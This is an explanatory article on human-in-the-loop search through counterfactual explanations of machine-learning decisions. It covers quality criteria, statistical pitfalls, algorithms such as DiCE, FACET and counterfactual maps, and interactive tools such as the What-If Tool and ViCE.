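# Human-in-the-loop search through large spaces of counterfactual explanations

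## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why does one behaviour have so many?

A counterfactual explanation states that a specific change to a system's input would have changed its output or behaviour. For example, a loan applicant who earned £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation shows what a decision depended on without describing how the system works inside, which makes it attractive for machine-learning models built from millions of interacting numbers. One decision usually has a great many counterfactual explanations, so analysts search through them with interactive tools while software proposes and sorts the possibilities. Researchers call this human-in-the-loop search because a person steers an otherwise automatic process.

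*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) describes a loan applicant with an income of $30,000 and a credit score of 600. The bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", and it classifies this application as "refuse". Either an income of $40,000 or a credit score of 700 would have reversed the decision. The refusal therefore has at least two explanations, and they suggest different remedies to the applicant.

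The same form of explanation works for a language model, a system that generates text in reply to a written prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigates a model that invented a file name when it called a software tool. The model's instructions included a rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An edit is a concrete change to the input, such as the removal of this rule. A candidate is a possible counterfactual explanation that nobody has yet accepted or rejected.

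### Where the idea comes from

The generally used formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They explain a score by giving the values of certain variables that led to it, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. They took the idea of the closest possible world from philosophy, so their ideal explanation changes the input as little as possible. Let f be the model, x the actual input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The closest counterfactual is the input x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

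They were addressing a legal problem: lawyers disagreed over whether the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and companies had reasons to keep their algorithms secret. A counterfactual could help someone understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without the company disclosing its algorithm. European case law has since moved some way towards this. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation.

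The idea had a forerunner in text classification. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues point out that this method did not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income, or to adding words.

The definition is still not quite settled. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine properties one might want from software that produces counterfactuals, prove that no software can have all nine, and derive five types of counterfactual from the combinations that are possible. The main division is between necessary and sufficient reasons. Suppose a classifier recommends the beach on every hot day and on no other. The heat is a necessary reason because the recommendation would have been different had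 the day not been hot. A sufficient reason is a new value that would change the outcome, such as the £45,000 in the loan example. Nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for single cases, and "counterfactual explanation" normally means that type.

### What makes one candidate better than another

Four criteria recur in the literature. Validity is whether running the system on the edited input produces the changed output. Proximity is how small the edit is under a chosen distance, and sparsity is how few features (or passages of a prompt) it changes. Plausibility is how closely the edited input resembles real inputs.

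Proximity depends heavily on how distance is measured, even though it sounds like the most objective of these. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. For each student, they asked what would have produced an exactly average prediction. The network predicted an above-average result for one student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. Under the ordinary squared distance, with race restricted to its two permitted codes, the closest counterfactual gave this student a GPA of −1.6.

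No such student can exist. The arithmetic is still correct: GPA runs over a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so a wild change in GPA counts as a short distance. Wachter and colleagues then switched to a distance that divides each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between the feature's values and their median. Because the formula adds up absolute changes instead of squaring them, it also favours edits that leave most features unchanged. With this formula, the counterfactual for the same student became an LSAT score of 32.4 with the same GPA. Both edits are valid for the same network and student, and they differ only because the distance formula changed.

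The best candidate by sparsity can also differ from the best by proximity. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refused applicant, a 30-year-old woman in temporary employment with an income of €25,000. Each row below is an edited version of her application that their example model would approve. Distances are straight-line, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

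| Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.03 |
| €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

The first row is best on sparsity and shows the applicant that her gender counted against her, but the third row is narrowly best on proximity and doesn't mention gender. A bank that would rather not mention gender could therefore choose proximity as its criterion, which looks respectable.

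For one fixed model, plausible counterfactuals also require the person to change more than sparse ones do. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) proved this in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, which compares methods that look for the sparsest change with methods that keep the edited input in regions where real data lie. Validity and proximity can also conflict, most visibly when a language model has to propose the counterfactual itself. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to alter the details of a case from an income dataset so that their own prediction would change. About 97% of the proposed edits worked when their size was unrestricted, but only 36% worked when the instructions asked for the smallest possible edit.

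### Flipping an output and shifting a rate

A counterfactual for the loan classifier is either valid or invalid. The classifier always gives the same output for the same application, so running it once on the edited application shows whether the output flips.

Language models usually choose each next word (more exactly, each fragment of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce an invented file name on one run and a sensible query on the next. An edit changes the behaviour rate, the share of repeated responses to one prompt in which a given behaviour appears. Measuring the change requires resampling, which means running the system repeatedly on both the original input and the edited one.

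In one such case, reported by Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model put the range at 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses (87%). The investigators then renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", left the rest of the code as it was, and drew 30 new responses. Only one (3%) contained the mistake, which is strong evidence that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model.

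To decide whether a response shows the behaviour, investigators in this work ask a second language model a yes-or-no question about it. The rate is the share of yes answers. They use the same wording for every response, so rates from different edits are comparable.

Researchers disagree about whether rerunning a model answers a counterfactual question, since the question concerns what would have happened on that one occasion. Two earlier research groups, led by Chatzi and Ravfogel, favoured a more complicated method that requires access to how the model makes its random choices. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this method builds in a preference for counterfactual outputs close to the original. That preference can be useful, but it is unsuitable for explanation, where an analyst is looking for small edits that produce a very different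 output. Beckers argues that the correct procedure is simply to run the model on the edited prompt enough times to estimate the output probabilities. This also works on commercial models whose code is secret. It becomes impractical when there are too many possible outputs to estimate the probability of each, but asking a yes-or-no question about each response removes that difficulty.

However, estimates from 30 responses are rough. If the true behaviour rate is p and the analyst draws n responses, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 9 percentage points for p = 0.5 and n = 30. Two batches from the same prompt will then differ by more than 25 points about one time in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues allow a wide margin for this error. In their evaluation data, an edit counts as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged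 only if the rate moves by at most 15. They therefore pass over weaker influences, and they don't investigate behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a loan model uses 20 features and each could take 5 alternative values. There are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to change one feature. There are 190 pairs of features with 25 combinations of new values each, which gives 4,750 ways to change two features. There are 1,140 triples with 125 combinations each, which gives 142,500 ways to change three. An analyst who allows changes to at most three features therefore has 147,350 possible edits to consider. Without that limit, there are about 3.7 quadrillion.

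The space of possible prompt edits is no smaller. A prompt of 100 sentences allows 100 single deletions, 4,950 deletions of two sentences and 161,700 of three, or 166,750 in total. At 30 responses each, testing them all would take about 5 million responses. Deletion is only the crudest kind of edit, and a sentence can also be reworded in more ways than anyone could list. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

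These are counts of candidates, most of which may well fail, but the valid ones tend to come in groups. If raising the income is enough to win approval, then raising the income and changing the applicant's postcode is probably enough too. In the example with 20 features, every valid change to a single feature is contained in 4,370 larger edits of two or three features, and many of these will also be valid but add no new information. Other valid edits are substantively different from one another, such as one that raises the income and one that improves the credit score.

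Some researchers call this abundance the Rashomon effect. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) uses the term and notes that it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, a user should see. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023) warns that without filtering, knowledge of the subject or user input, the alternatives are likely to overwhelm people.

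### Who does what

Software does most of the search. It generates candidates, runs the system on them, discards those that fail and ranks the rest, usually with a search algorithm that visits only a small part of the space. Karvonen and colleagues let an AI agent choose the edits, and it tests only 5 to 15 per behaviour, fewer than one for every ten thousand deletions counted above.

The analyst must decide which behaviour needs explaining, which features may change and how far, and what counts as a small change, because the software cannot work these out. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two home buyers, one of whom wants a larger house while the other cares only about the neighbourhood, so no single distance measure suits both. Their system DECE, an interactive display for models of tabular data, lets users set limits on the changes, then inspect and compare the resulting counterfactuals.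 Users can also select a slice, which is a subgroup of cases that share a describable property, such as patients with low blood glucose, and see whether the slice's counterfactuals have something in common. If they do, the analyst has a hypothesis about the model, and can adjust the slice and look again.

Human judgement remains important when software does most of the searching. Karvonen and colleagues report that the most laborious part of building their system was teaching it which behaviours were worth asking about. With written criteria alone, it kept choosing dull ones, and they went through many rounds of reading its choices by hand.

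### Looking for patterns and testing them

An analyst who adjusts a slice and looks again is doing exploratory analysis, which means looking for patterns in data without fixing a hypothesis in advance. In a confirmatory test, the analyst fixes the hypothesis before seeing the data used to test it. Both are legitimate, but presenting an exploratory result as a confirmatory one is misleading.

Suppose an analyst tries 200 deletions on a prompt and finds one that lowers the rate of some behaviour from 20 responses in 30 to 11 in 30. This gives the analyst reason to suspect that the deleted sentence affects the behaviour. To confirm it, the analyst would write down the edit, the yes-or-no question and the size of change that would count, and then draw new responses to both versions of the prompt. The original 60 responses can't confirm the effect, because the analyst used them to pick the sentence.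 New responses are easy to get from a language model, whereas doctors and economists can seldom get new data so easily. But these responses confirm the finding only for that prompt. That the sentence has the same effect elsewhere is a separate hypothesis, which the analyst would need other prompts to test.

The usual measure of surprise in such a test is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the edit had no effect. For the drop from 20 to 11, the p-value is about 4%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time they test an edit that has no effect.

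The risk of at least one false positive grows with every further test, which is called the multiple comparisons problem. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, work through the case of ten tests. If the tests are independent and no effect exists in any of them, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one. Koonchanok and colleagues point out that the problem also affects people who never calculate a p-value. Someone who flicks through charts until one looks interesting has informally tested every chart they looked at, including the dull ones.

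If an analyst tested all 166,750 deletions at the 5% level and none had any effect, up to about 8,300 would still look significant. Many of these would show drops comparable to the one from 20 to 11. Renaming the parameters produced a fall from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, which has a p-value below one in a billion and would stand out even in a search of that size.

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer on every rerun, so chance doesn't affect the result for a single case. Chance matters once the analyst generalises, for instance from a dozen refused applicants to a claim about how the model treats young applicants. An analyst who looks at hundreds of slices of the data will find a few that appear striking only because of who happened to be in it.

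An analyst who expects to report many findings may care more about how many are false than about whether any are. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, and it can be far above 5% even when every test uses the 5% level. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate edits have a real effect and the tests detect 40 of them. Of the 950 edits with no effect, 5%, or about 48, also pass by chance. The analyst then reports about 88 findings, and more than half of them are false.

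## How does software generate, prune and rank the candidates?

A computer could test all 147,350 edits of the 20-feature loan model, but that count includes only five alternative values per feature. Income alone can take thousands of values, so the real number of edits is far larger. Software for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications) therefore usually treats the search as an optimisation problem. It gives each edit a penalty and looks for the edits with the lowest penalties.

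### Searching for one counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues defined the closest counterfactual as the smallest change that produces the desired output. Many algorithms can't enforce that condition directly, so they add a penalty for missing the desired output and minimise the sum:

loss(f(c), y) + λ · d(c, x)

Here x is the original input, c is the candidate and y is the desired output. The loss is large when the model's output for c is far from y, and d(c, x) is the distance between the candidate and the original. The weight λ sets how much a unit of distance counts relative to a unit of loss.

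Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone and approves any score above 0. An applicant with £30,000 scores −2, and each extra £1,000 adds 0.2, so approval begins just above £40,000. The penalty is the loss plus λ times the distance from the original income. Let the loss be 1 minus the score, or zero once the score reaches 1, and let a £10,000 rise count as a distance of 1. With λ = 1, leaving the income at £30,000 gives a penalty of 3, while raising it to £45,000 gives 1.5, the lowest possible. With λ = 3, the same rise gives 4.5, and the lowest penalty comes from changing nothing, so the software returns the original application, which the model still rejects. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee validity, and the software has to run the model on the result to check.

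The search stopped at £45,000, although slightly over £40,000 would have been enough, because it used a version of the hinge loss, which falls to zero only when the candidate is past the boundary by a set margin. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, chose a hinge loss because the obvious alternatives overshoot more. For example, if the loss measures how far the predicted probability of approval is from 100%, the software can keep lowering it by raising the income well beyond the point at which the model approves the loan.

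Many programs use gradient descent to find the minimum. They calculate how a small change in each feature would alter the total penalty, take a step in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. This works for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks, but not directly for models built from decision trees, whose output jumps at fixed thresholds.

### Searching for a diverse set

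Mothilal and colleagues extended this objective to a set of k candidates, c₁ to cₖ. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is the average prediction loss, and the second is the average distance from the original. The third rewards diversity using the determinant det(K), a single number computed from the whole k-by-k matrix K. The entry in row i and column j of K is 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), which is near 1 when the two candidates are close together and near 0 when they are far apart.

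With two candidates, the diagonal entries are 1 and both other entries are a = 1/(1 + d), so the determinant is 1 − a². If the candidates are 0.25 apart, a is 0.8 and the determinant is 0.36. If they are 3 apart, a is 0.25 and the determinant is about 0.94. The determinant is 0 for identical candidates and never exceeds 1. The term therefore penalises near-duplicates heavily but rewards moving well-separated candidates further apart only slightly.

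Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values. Suppose two valid candidates both raise only the income, one by more than the other. With these weights, each unit of separation adds 0.25 to the distance term. The best separation is 1, where the determinant is 0.75. Increasing the separation from 1 to 3 adds more to the distance term than to the determinant. But if one candidate raises the income and the other improves the credit score, they can be far apart while both stay close to the original application. The objective therefore favours sets whose members change different features.

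In larger sets, one pair of identical candidates makes the determinant zero, no matter how varied the others are. DiCE adds small random numbers to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the calculation stable.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks trained on four datasets, with 500 inputs from each and up to ten counterfactuals per input. Nearly all the counterfactuals were valid and distinct. Methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested rose, and on a dataset about bail decisions they never found more than six for any input. In exchange, DiCE's counterfactuals were generally further from the original input. A later paper, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), reports validity for DiCE of at least 96% on three datasets with the default weights, but between 68% and 99% on a dataset about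 hospital triage. Mathematical diversity also may not help the person reading the counterfactuals. In *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, Tompkins, Singh and Miller found that it had no benefit for people's understanding or trust.

Some methods avoid weights by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on all criteria. In the earlier table of five edited loan applications, a method that used sparsity and distance would keep only the first and third rows, because the other three are worse than the first on both. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a package for the programming language R, compares one such method, MOC, with two others, WhatIf and NICE. MOC returned the most unbeaten candidates on average. WhatIf was the fastest, but it changed so many features that its results were hard to interpret. NICE took 17 times as long as MOC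 on average when there were many features. With 100 features, it may have to evaluate 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 versions of the input for each of its three scoring rules.

### What pruning removes, and what it can wrongly remove

Mothilal and colleagues give an example from LendingClub, an American lending company. Their model predicted that a borrower would default, and DiCE returned four altered versions of the borrower, each of whom the model predicted would repay. A dash means no change.

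| | Years employed | Income | Open accounts | Years of credit history | Loan grade | Home | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | $69,996 | 4 | 26 | D | mortgage | debt | NY |
| A | – | $61,477 | – | – | B | – | purchase | – |
| B | 10 | $83,280 | 1 | 23 | A | – | – | TX |
| C | 10 | $69,798 | – | 40 | A | – | – | – |
| D | 10 | $130,572 | – | – | A | rent | – | – |

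All four candidates are valid, but none would help the borrower much. Each requires a better loan grade, which LendingClub itself assigns. Candidate B also requires the borrower's credit history to shrink by three years. Software can remove such candidates with rules about which features may change and how, but every rule can also remove candidates worth seeing.

The simplest rule is to fix a feature. Fixing the loan grade would eliminate all four candidates, so the software would have to search again with the grade held constant. Fixing a feature makes sense for a borrower who wants advice, but it can mislead an analyst checking a model for bias. In the bail dataset, Mothilal and colleagues' model predicted that an African-American woman with ten previous offences would reoffend. One of her counterfactuals changed only her race, to Caucasian. An analyst who had fixed race because nobody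 can change it would never have seen this candidate, the most important one in the set for checking bias.

Permitted ranges work similarly. A limit of $100,000 on income would remove candidate D. But the limit is often a guess, and it would remove a candidate at $100,500 as well as one at $1 million. One alternative is to penalize large changes instead of forbidding them, so that these candidates rank lower but stay on the list.

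A plausibility rule removes candidates that don't resemble real cases. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, applied one to random forests. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts a case by a series of questions such as "is the income above £35,000?" The thresholds in these questions divide all possible inputs into boxes, and every case in a box gets the same output from the forest. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada search only boxes that contain at least one real data point. The search is very fast and more likely to give realistic results. However, an empty box may describe someone who could easily exist, so people with unusual circumstances are the most likely to lose a good option.

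Causal rules deal with features that depend on each other. For example, someone who gains a degree must also get older. Mothilal and colleagues let users state such relationships as pairs of features and discard candidates that violate them. On an income dataset, almost 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the person's education, and over a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half were infeasible because they suggested less education.

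That is a strong case for filtering, but the age rule also discards correct advice for a student who will graduate next month, before their next birthday. It also removes useful evidence about the model. Even when an edit that raises education but not age is impossible as advice, it isolates the effect of education on the model's output. Changing both features at once leaves the analyst unsure which one mattered.

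If software filters candidates only after the search, a user who requests ten counterfactuals may get only five. Mothilal and colleagues applied their causal rules after the search, but they acknowledge that building the rules into the search would be more efficient.

### FACET: regions computed in advance

All of these rules depend on the user, who may want to change them several times. If each change starts a new search, the tool may be too slow for interactive use. FACET avoids this by doing most of the computation before anyone asks a question. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated it at the database conference VLDB in *Counterfactual Explanation Analytics* (2024).

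FACET works on random forests and similar models, and it explains decisions with regions instead of single points. A counterfactual region is a set of ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500 together with savings between $6,000 and $8,000, within which the model approves every application. A conventional counterfactual might give only a single savings figure, such as $7,000, so the applicant wouldn't know whether $6,900 would also be enough. The width of each range in a region shows how much that value can vary without losing the approval. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) had already proposed rules that would change a decision with high probability, whereas FACET guarantees the outcome as long as the model stays the same.

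To prepare, FACET first analyses the trained model and generates many regions, favouring large ones with realistic combinations of values. It then builds an index to find the relevant regions without checking them all. For each feature, it chooses several dividing values, which together form a grid, and records which side of each value every region's edges fall on. It stores these records as strings of ones and zeros, with one digit per region.

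For example, suppose FACET has stored five regions and needs those that overlap the part of the grid where income is between $1,000 and $2,000. One string has a 1 for each region whose upper income limit is above $1,000, say 11011. Another has a 1 for each region whose lower limit is below $2,000, say 10110. Only the first and fourth positions have a 1 in both strings, so only the first and fourth regions overlap. Computers compare such strings quickly. FACET repeats the comparison for the other features, loads the few regions that remain and checks them against the user's conditions. If none fits, it moves on to neighbouring parts of the grid.

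In a query, the user can keep gender and rent fixed, require savings between $6,000 and $10,000, set a minimum width for each range and ask for the three closest regions that qualify. The user can also weight each feature, so that changes they would find difficult count as longer distances.

VanNostrand, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested FACET on eight public datasets and report explanations similar in quality to those of leading methods in about a tenth of the time. Three outside reviewers reran the experiments on their own computers and obtained nearly identical figures, according to *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2024 Paper* (VanNostrand, Kanellis and colleagues, 2024). The original tests used four cores of a server processor and 16 GB of memory, so FACET doesn't need exceptional hardware.

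The main speed comparison used forests of ten trees, each at most five questions deep. Forests in practical use often have a hundred trees or more, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the size of the forest. VanNostrand (2024) reports in *FACET VLDB 2024 Demo Talking Points* that the loan demonstration stored about 20,000 regions and that tests ranged from 100 to 1 million. FACET can return only stored regions. Every point in them is valid, but a closer counterfactual may exist in a region that FACET never generated.

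### Exact answers at interactive speed

Before 2026, users had to wait for software to find the provably closest counterfactual for a forest, because the leading exact method, OCEAN, solves a new optimisation problem for every case. Axel Parmentier and Thibaut Vidal introduced OCEAN in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021). In *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), Khouna, Ferry and Vidal present a method that is also exact but does some of the computation in advance.

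Their software first converts the forest into an equivalent set of boxes that together cover every possible input. It then arranges the boxes for each outcome in a hierarchy, with small groups of neighbouring boxes inside larger ones. To explain a refusal, it looks for the nearest box with the outcome "approve". It calculates the shortest distance at which any box in a group could lie, and starts with the group where this distance is smallest. Once it has found an approved box at a distance of, say, 0.4, it can skip every group whose boxes must all be further away. It is therefore guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual while examining only a small part of the hierarchy.

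Khouna and colleagues compared this method with OCEAN and four approximate ones on forests of 100 trees. LIRE is Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's search of boxes that contain real data. Feature Tweaking alters the input to satisfy one tree at a time, and EECE, published in 2025, improves on it by using the structure of the whole forest. The version of DiCE in this test tries random samples, because forests have no gradients to follow. These are the results for one of the medical datasets:

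| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Time for 1,000 cases (seconds) | No valid result | Distance compared with the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 14 | 42,983 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual maps | 467 | 32 | 0% | 1.0 |
| EECE | 16 | 29 | 0% | 1.1 |
| LIRE | 16 | 2 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Feature Tweaking | – | 178 | 79% | 3.2 |
| DiCE | – | 1,278 | 1% | 4.4 |

OCEAN took almost 12 hours to explain 1,000 cases. The new method took just over eight minutes including preparation, and then about 32 milliseconds per case. On a credit dataset, DiCE found no valid counterfactual for 17% of cases although one always existed. An analyst who relied on DiCE there could wrongly conclude that nothing would have changed the decision.

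The last column is a harsher test for some methods than for others. DiCE aims for variety as well as closeness, and LIRE deliberately ignores boxes without real data. Some of LIRE's extra distance therefore comes from its preference for plausible candidates, but the figures don't show how much. Khouna and colleagues left FACET out of the comparison, so it's unclear whether LIRE or FACET would be faster on the same forest.

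Counterfactual maps can be slow to prepare. The largest forest in the tests, with 1,000 trees, took almost two hours. Khouna and colleagues therefore built a version that stops after finding a million boxes. It records the distance to the nearest known approved box and to the nearest unexplored area. If the approved box is at least as close, nothing in the unexplored area can be closer, so the result is optimal. Otherwise, the result is farther away than the closest possible one by at most the difference between the two distances. This version cut the two hours to three minutes, and every result in the tests was still provably the closest.

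Other recent work extends the search to different kinds of model. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) covers clustering, in which software sorts cases into groups that nobody defined beforehand. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) covers models that predict from examples supplied with the case, without separate training for the task. Methods such as DiCE assume one fixed, trained model, but an in-context model's decision boundary can move when the supplied examples change, and a map computed in advance would then be out of date.

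### Why the order of the list changes

An exact search finds the closest candidate only under the distance measure it is given. The applicant in DECE's example needed either $10,000 more income or a credit score 100 points higher. Which edit is smaller depends on how the software scales the two features. The table below uses invented ranges and median absolute deviations (MADs). Incomes run from $0 to $200,000 with a MAD of $5,000, and credit scores run from 300 to 850 with a MAD of 70.

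| Scaling | Size of the income edit | Size of the credit score edit | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in dollars | 10,000 | 100 | credit score |
| Income in thousands of dollars | 10 | 100 | income |
| Each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | income |
| Each change divided by the MAD | 2.00 | 1.43 | credit score |

The first two rows differ only in the unit of income. The last two use standard methods, but their results differ because a few very high incomes stretch the range, which makes an ordinary pay rise look tiny. Mothilal and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1 during the search but measured the results on the original scales. They consider rescaling a sensible default but would prefer an interface where users state how much each feature matters to them.

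Changes between categories are harder to scale. DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1, so moving from a high-school diploma to a doctorate counts the same as moving to a bachelor's degree.

Which candidate is closest also depends on the formula that combines the changes. Suppose that, after scaling, candidate A changes one feature by 0.5, candidate B changes two features by 0.35 each and candidate C changes three by 0.3 each. If the software adds up the changes, A is closest, at 0.5. If it uses straight-line distance, B is closest, at 0.495 against 0.5 for A and 0.52 for C. If it counts only the largest single change, C is closest, at 0.3. Khouna and colleagues' software can use any of these formulas, and its answer would be provably optimal under the one chosen. They note that adding up the changes or counting only the largest often produces ties, in which case the software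 may return any of the tied candidates.

In *An Interactive Interface for Feature Space Navigation*, Cappuccio, Beretta and colleagues (2024) observe that most distance formulas treat a £300 pay rise as equally difficult for someone who earns £1,000 and someone who earns £3,000. Most also leave out circumstances outside the data, such as the jobs available nearby, and don't adapt to users' feedback on the results.

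Chance can also affect which candidates the software finds. DiCE starts from random points, which depend on a random seed (the number that initializes the random number generator). Suppose a model would approve an applicant with either a higher income or a smaller loan. Gradient descent may end at the higher-income solution if it starts from a point with a high income, and at the smaller-loan solution if it starts from a point with a small loan. Each solution is better than anything close to it, so the search stops there even if the other has a lower penalty. Mothilal and colleagues used this effect in one of their comparison methods, which ran the single-counterfactual search from several random starting points to collect different candidates. An exact search doesn't depend on a random start, although it still depends on the scaling and the distance formula.

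Summaries of many counterfactuals may be more stable than the lists themselves. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* used DiCE to estimate how important each feature was. When the weight on diversity fell from 1 to 0.25, the importance scores hardly changed, with correlations above 0.96 on all four datasets. However, the top candidate in each list can change even when the average importance stays the same. An analyst who cares about one case can repeat the search with several seeds, scalings and distance formulas to see which candidates stay near the top.

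## What can an analyst do in the interactive tools for tabular models?

The simplest way to look for a counterfactual is to change a value by hand and run the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google display that lets people do this without writing code. ViCE and DECE followed in 2020, AdViCE in 2021 and CFTree in 2025. Together, they added automatic searches, limits on edits, tests of rules about subgroups, and a view of the steps leading to each counterfactual.

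### Editing a case and finding its neighbour

The What-If Tool shows every case in a dataset as a dot. The analyst can click on a dot, edit that case's values and rerun the model. In one demonstration, a neural network uses census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. The network gave a person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5. Raising the capital gains to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991 and flipped the prediction.

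The analyst can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, which in this tool is the most similar real case with a different prediction. For the same person, it was someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gains. It seemed odd that both higher and lower gains went with a high income. A third display, the partial dependence plot, shows how the score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Here it showed that the network gave high scores to people with large gains or none, and low scores to people with small gains. About 90% of the people in the data had none, so a zero indicated little about income.

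A real neighbour is always plausible, because that person exists, but usually differs in several features at once. An analyst can instead change a single feature by hand, though the edited record may not describe a real person.

The What-If Tool's distance formula divides the difference between two numeric values by the feature's standard deviation. For categorical features, the distance is 0 if two cases share a value; otherwise, it is the probability that two randomly chosen cases share a value. A change of gender therefore counts as 0.5 in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, and a change of job code counts as 0.01 in a dataset with 100 equally common codes.

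This matters for the best-known finding in the paper. A group of MIT students trained a linear classifier to imitate the Boston police's decisions about whom to search or frisk, using a dataset of more than 150,000 encounters. They expected age, gender and race to matter. But for many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID, and they concluded that the officer was the most important feature. The tool led them to something they hadn't planned to study. However, because a department has many officers, a change of officer counts as a tiny difference in the formula, and such neighbours rank near the top. The result is therefore good evidence that the officer affected the classifier's output, but weak evidence that the officer mattered more than race. It also concerns the students' classifier, which may not have imitated the police accurately.

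Another user, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company, loaded 2,000 cases and edited several by hand. One supposedly important feature had a flat partial dependence plot in every case the researcher looked at. The researcher then checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model in live use. This evidence is stronger than the students' because the researcher confirmed the problem in the code.

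Hand editing involves a lot of guesswork when there are many features. *User-Driven Counterfactual Generator* (Beretta, Cappuccio and Marchiori Manerba, 2023) reduces it by colouring each feature's slider according to the score the model would give at every position. When the user moves one slider, the software recalculates all the colours. Users choose every edit themselves, so they can follow their own sense of what would be easy to change. But the colours show only the effect of moving one slider next, so a user can easily miss two changes that work only in combination.

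### Limiting what may change

*ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) searches for a counterfactual automatically and lets the user lock features that must stay the same. It is designed for people who deal with clients or patients, such as loan officers and doctors. The software divides each feature's values into ten bins. At each step, it tries moving each unlocked feature up or down by one bin, then keeps the single move that shifts the model's score furthest in the desired direction. It stops when the prediction flips, or when any further move would change more than five features or shift one by more than five bins.

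Gomez and colleagues demonstrate the locks on data about home-equity loans, using a model that predicts whether a borrower will pay on time. The model gave one applicant a 29% probability of doing so. With the applicant's external risk score locked, ViCE proposed more accounts in good standing, a longer time since the last missed payment and slightly more recent credit inquiries. An applicant in a hurry can't wait for time-dependent features to change, so the researchers locked those. ViCE first switched to the average age of the applicant's accounts, which also depends on time. When they locked that too, ViCE found no counterfactual.

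They took this as a sign that the model relied heavily on time-based features for this applicant. That is plausible, but the search takes the best single step each time and never goes back, so it can miss a valid combination even within its own limits.

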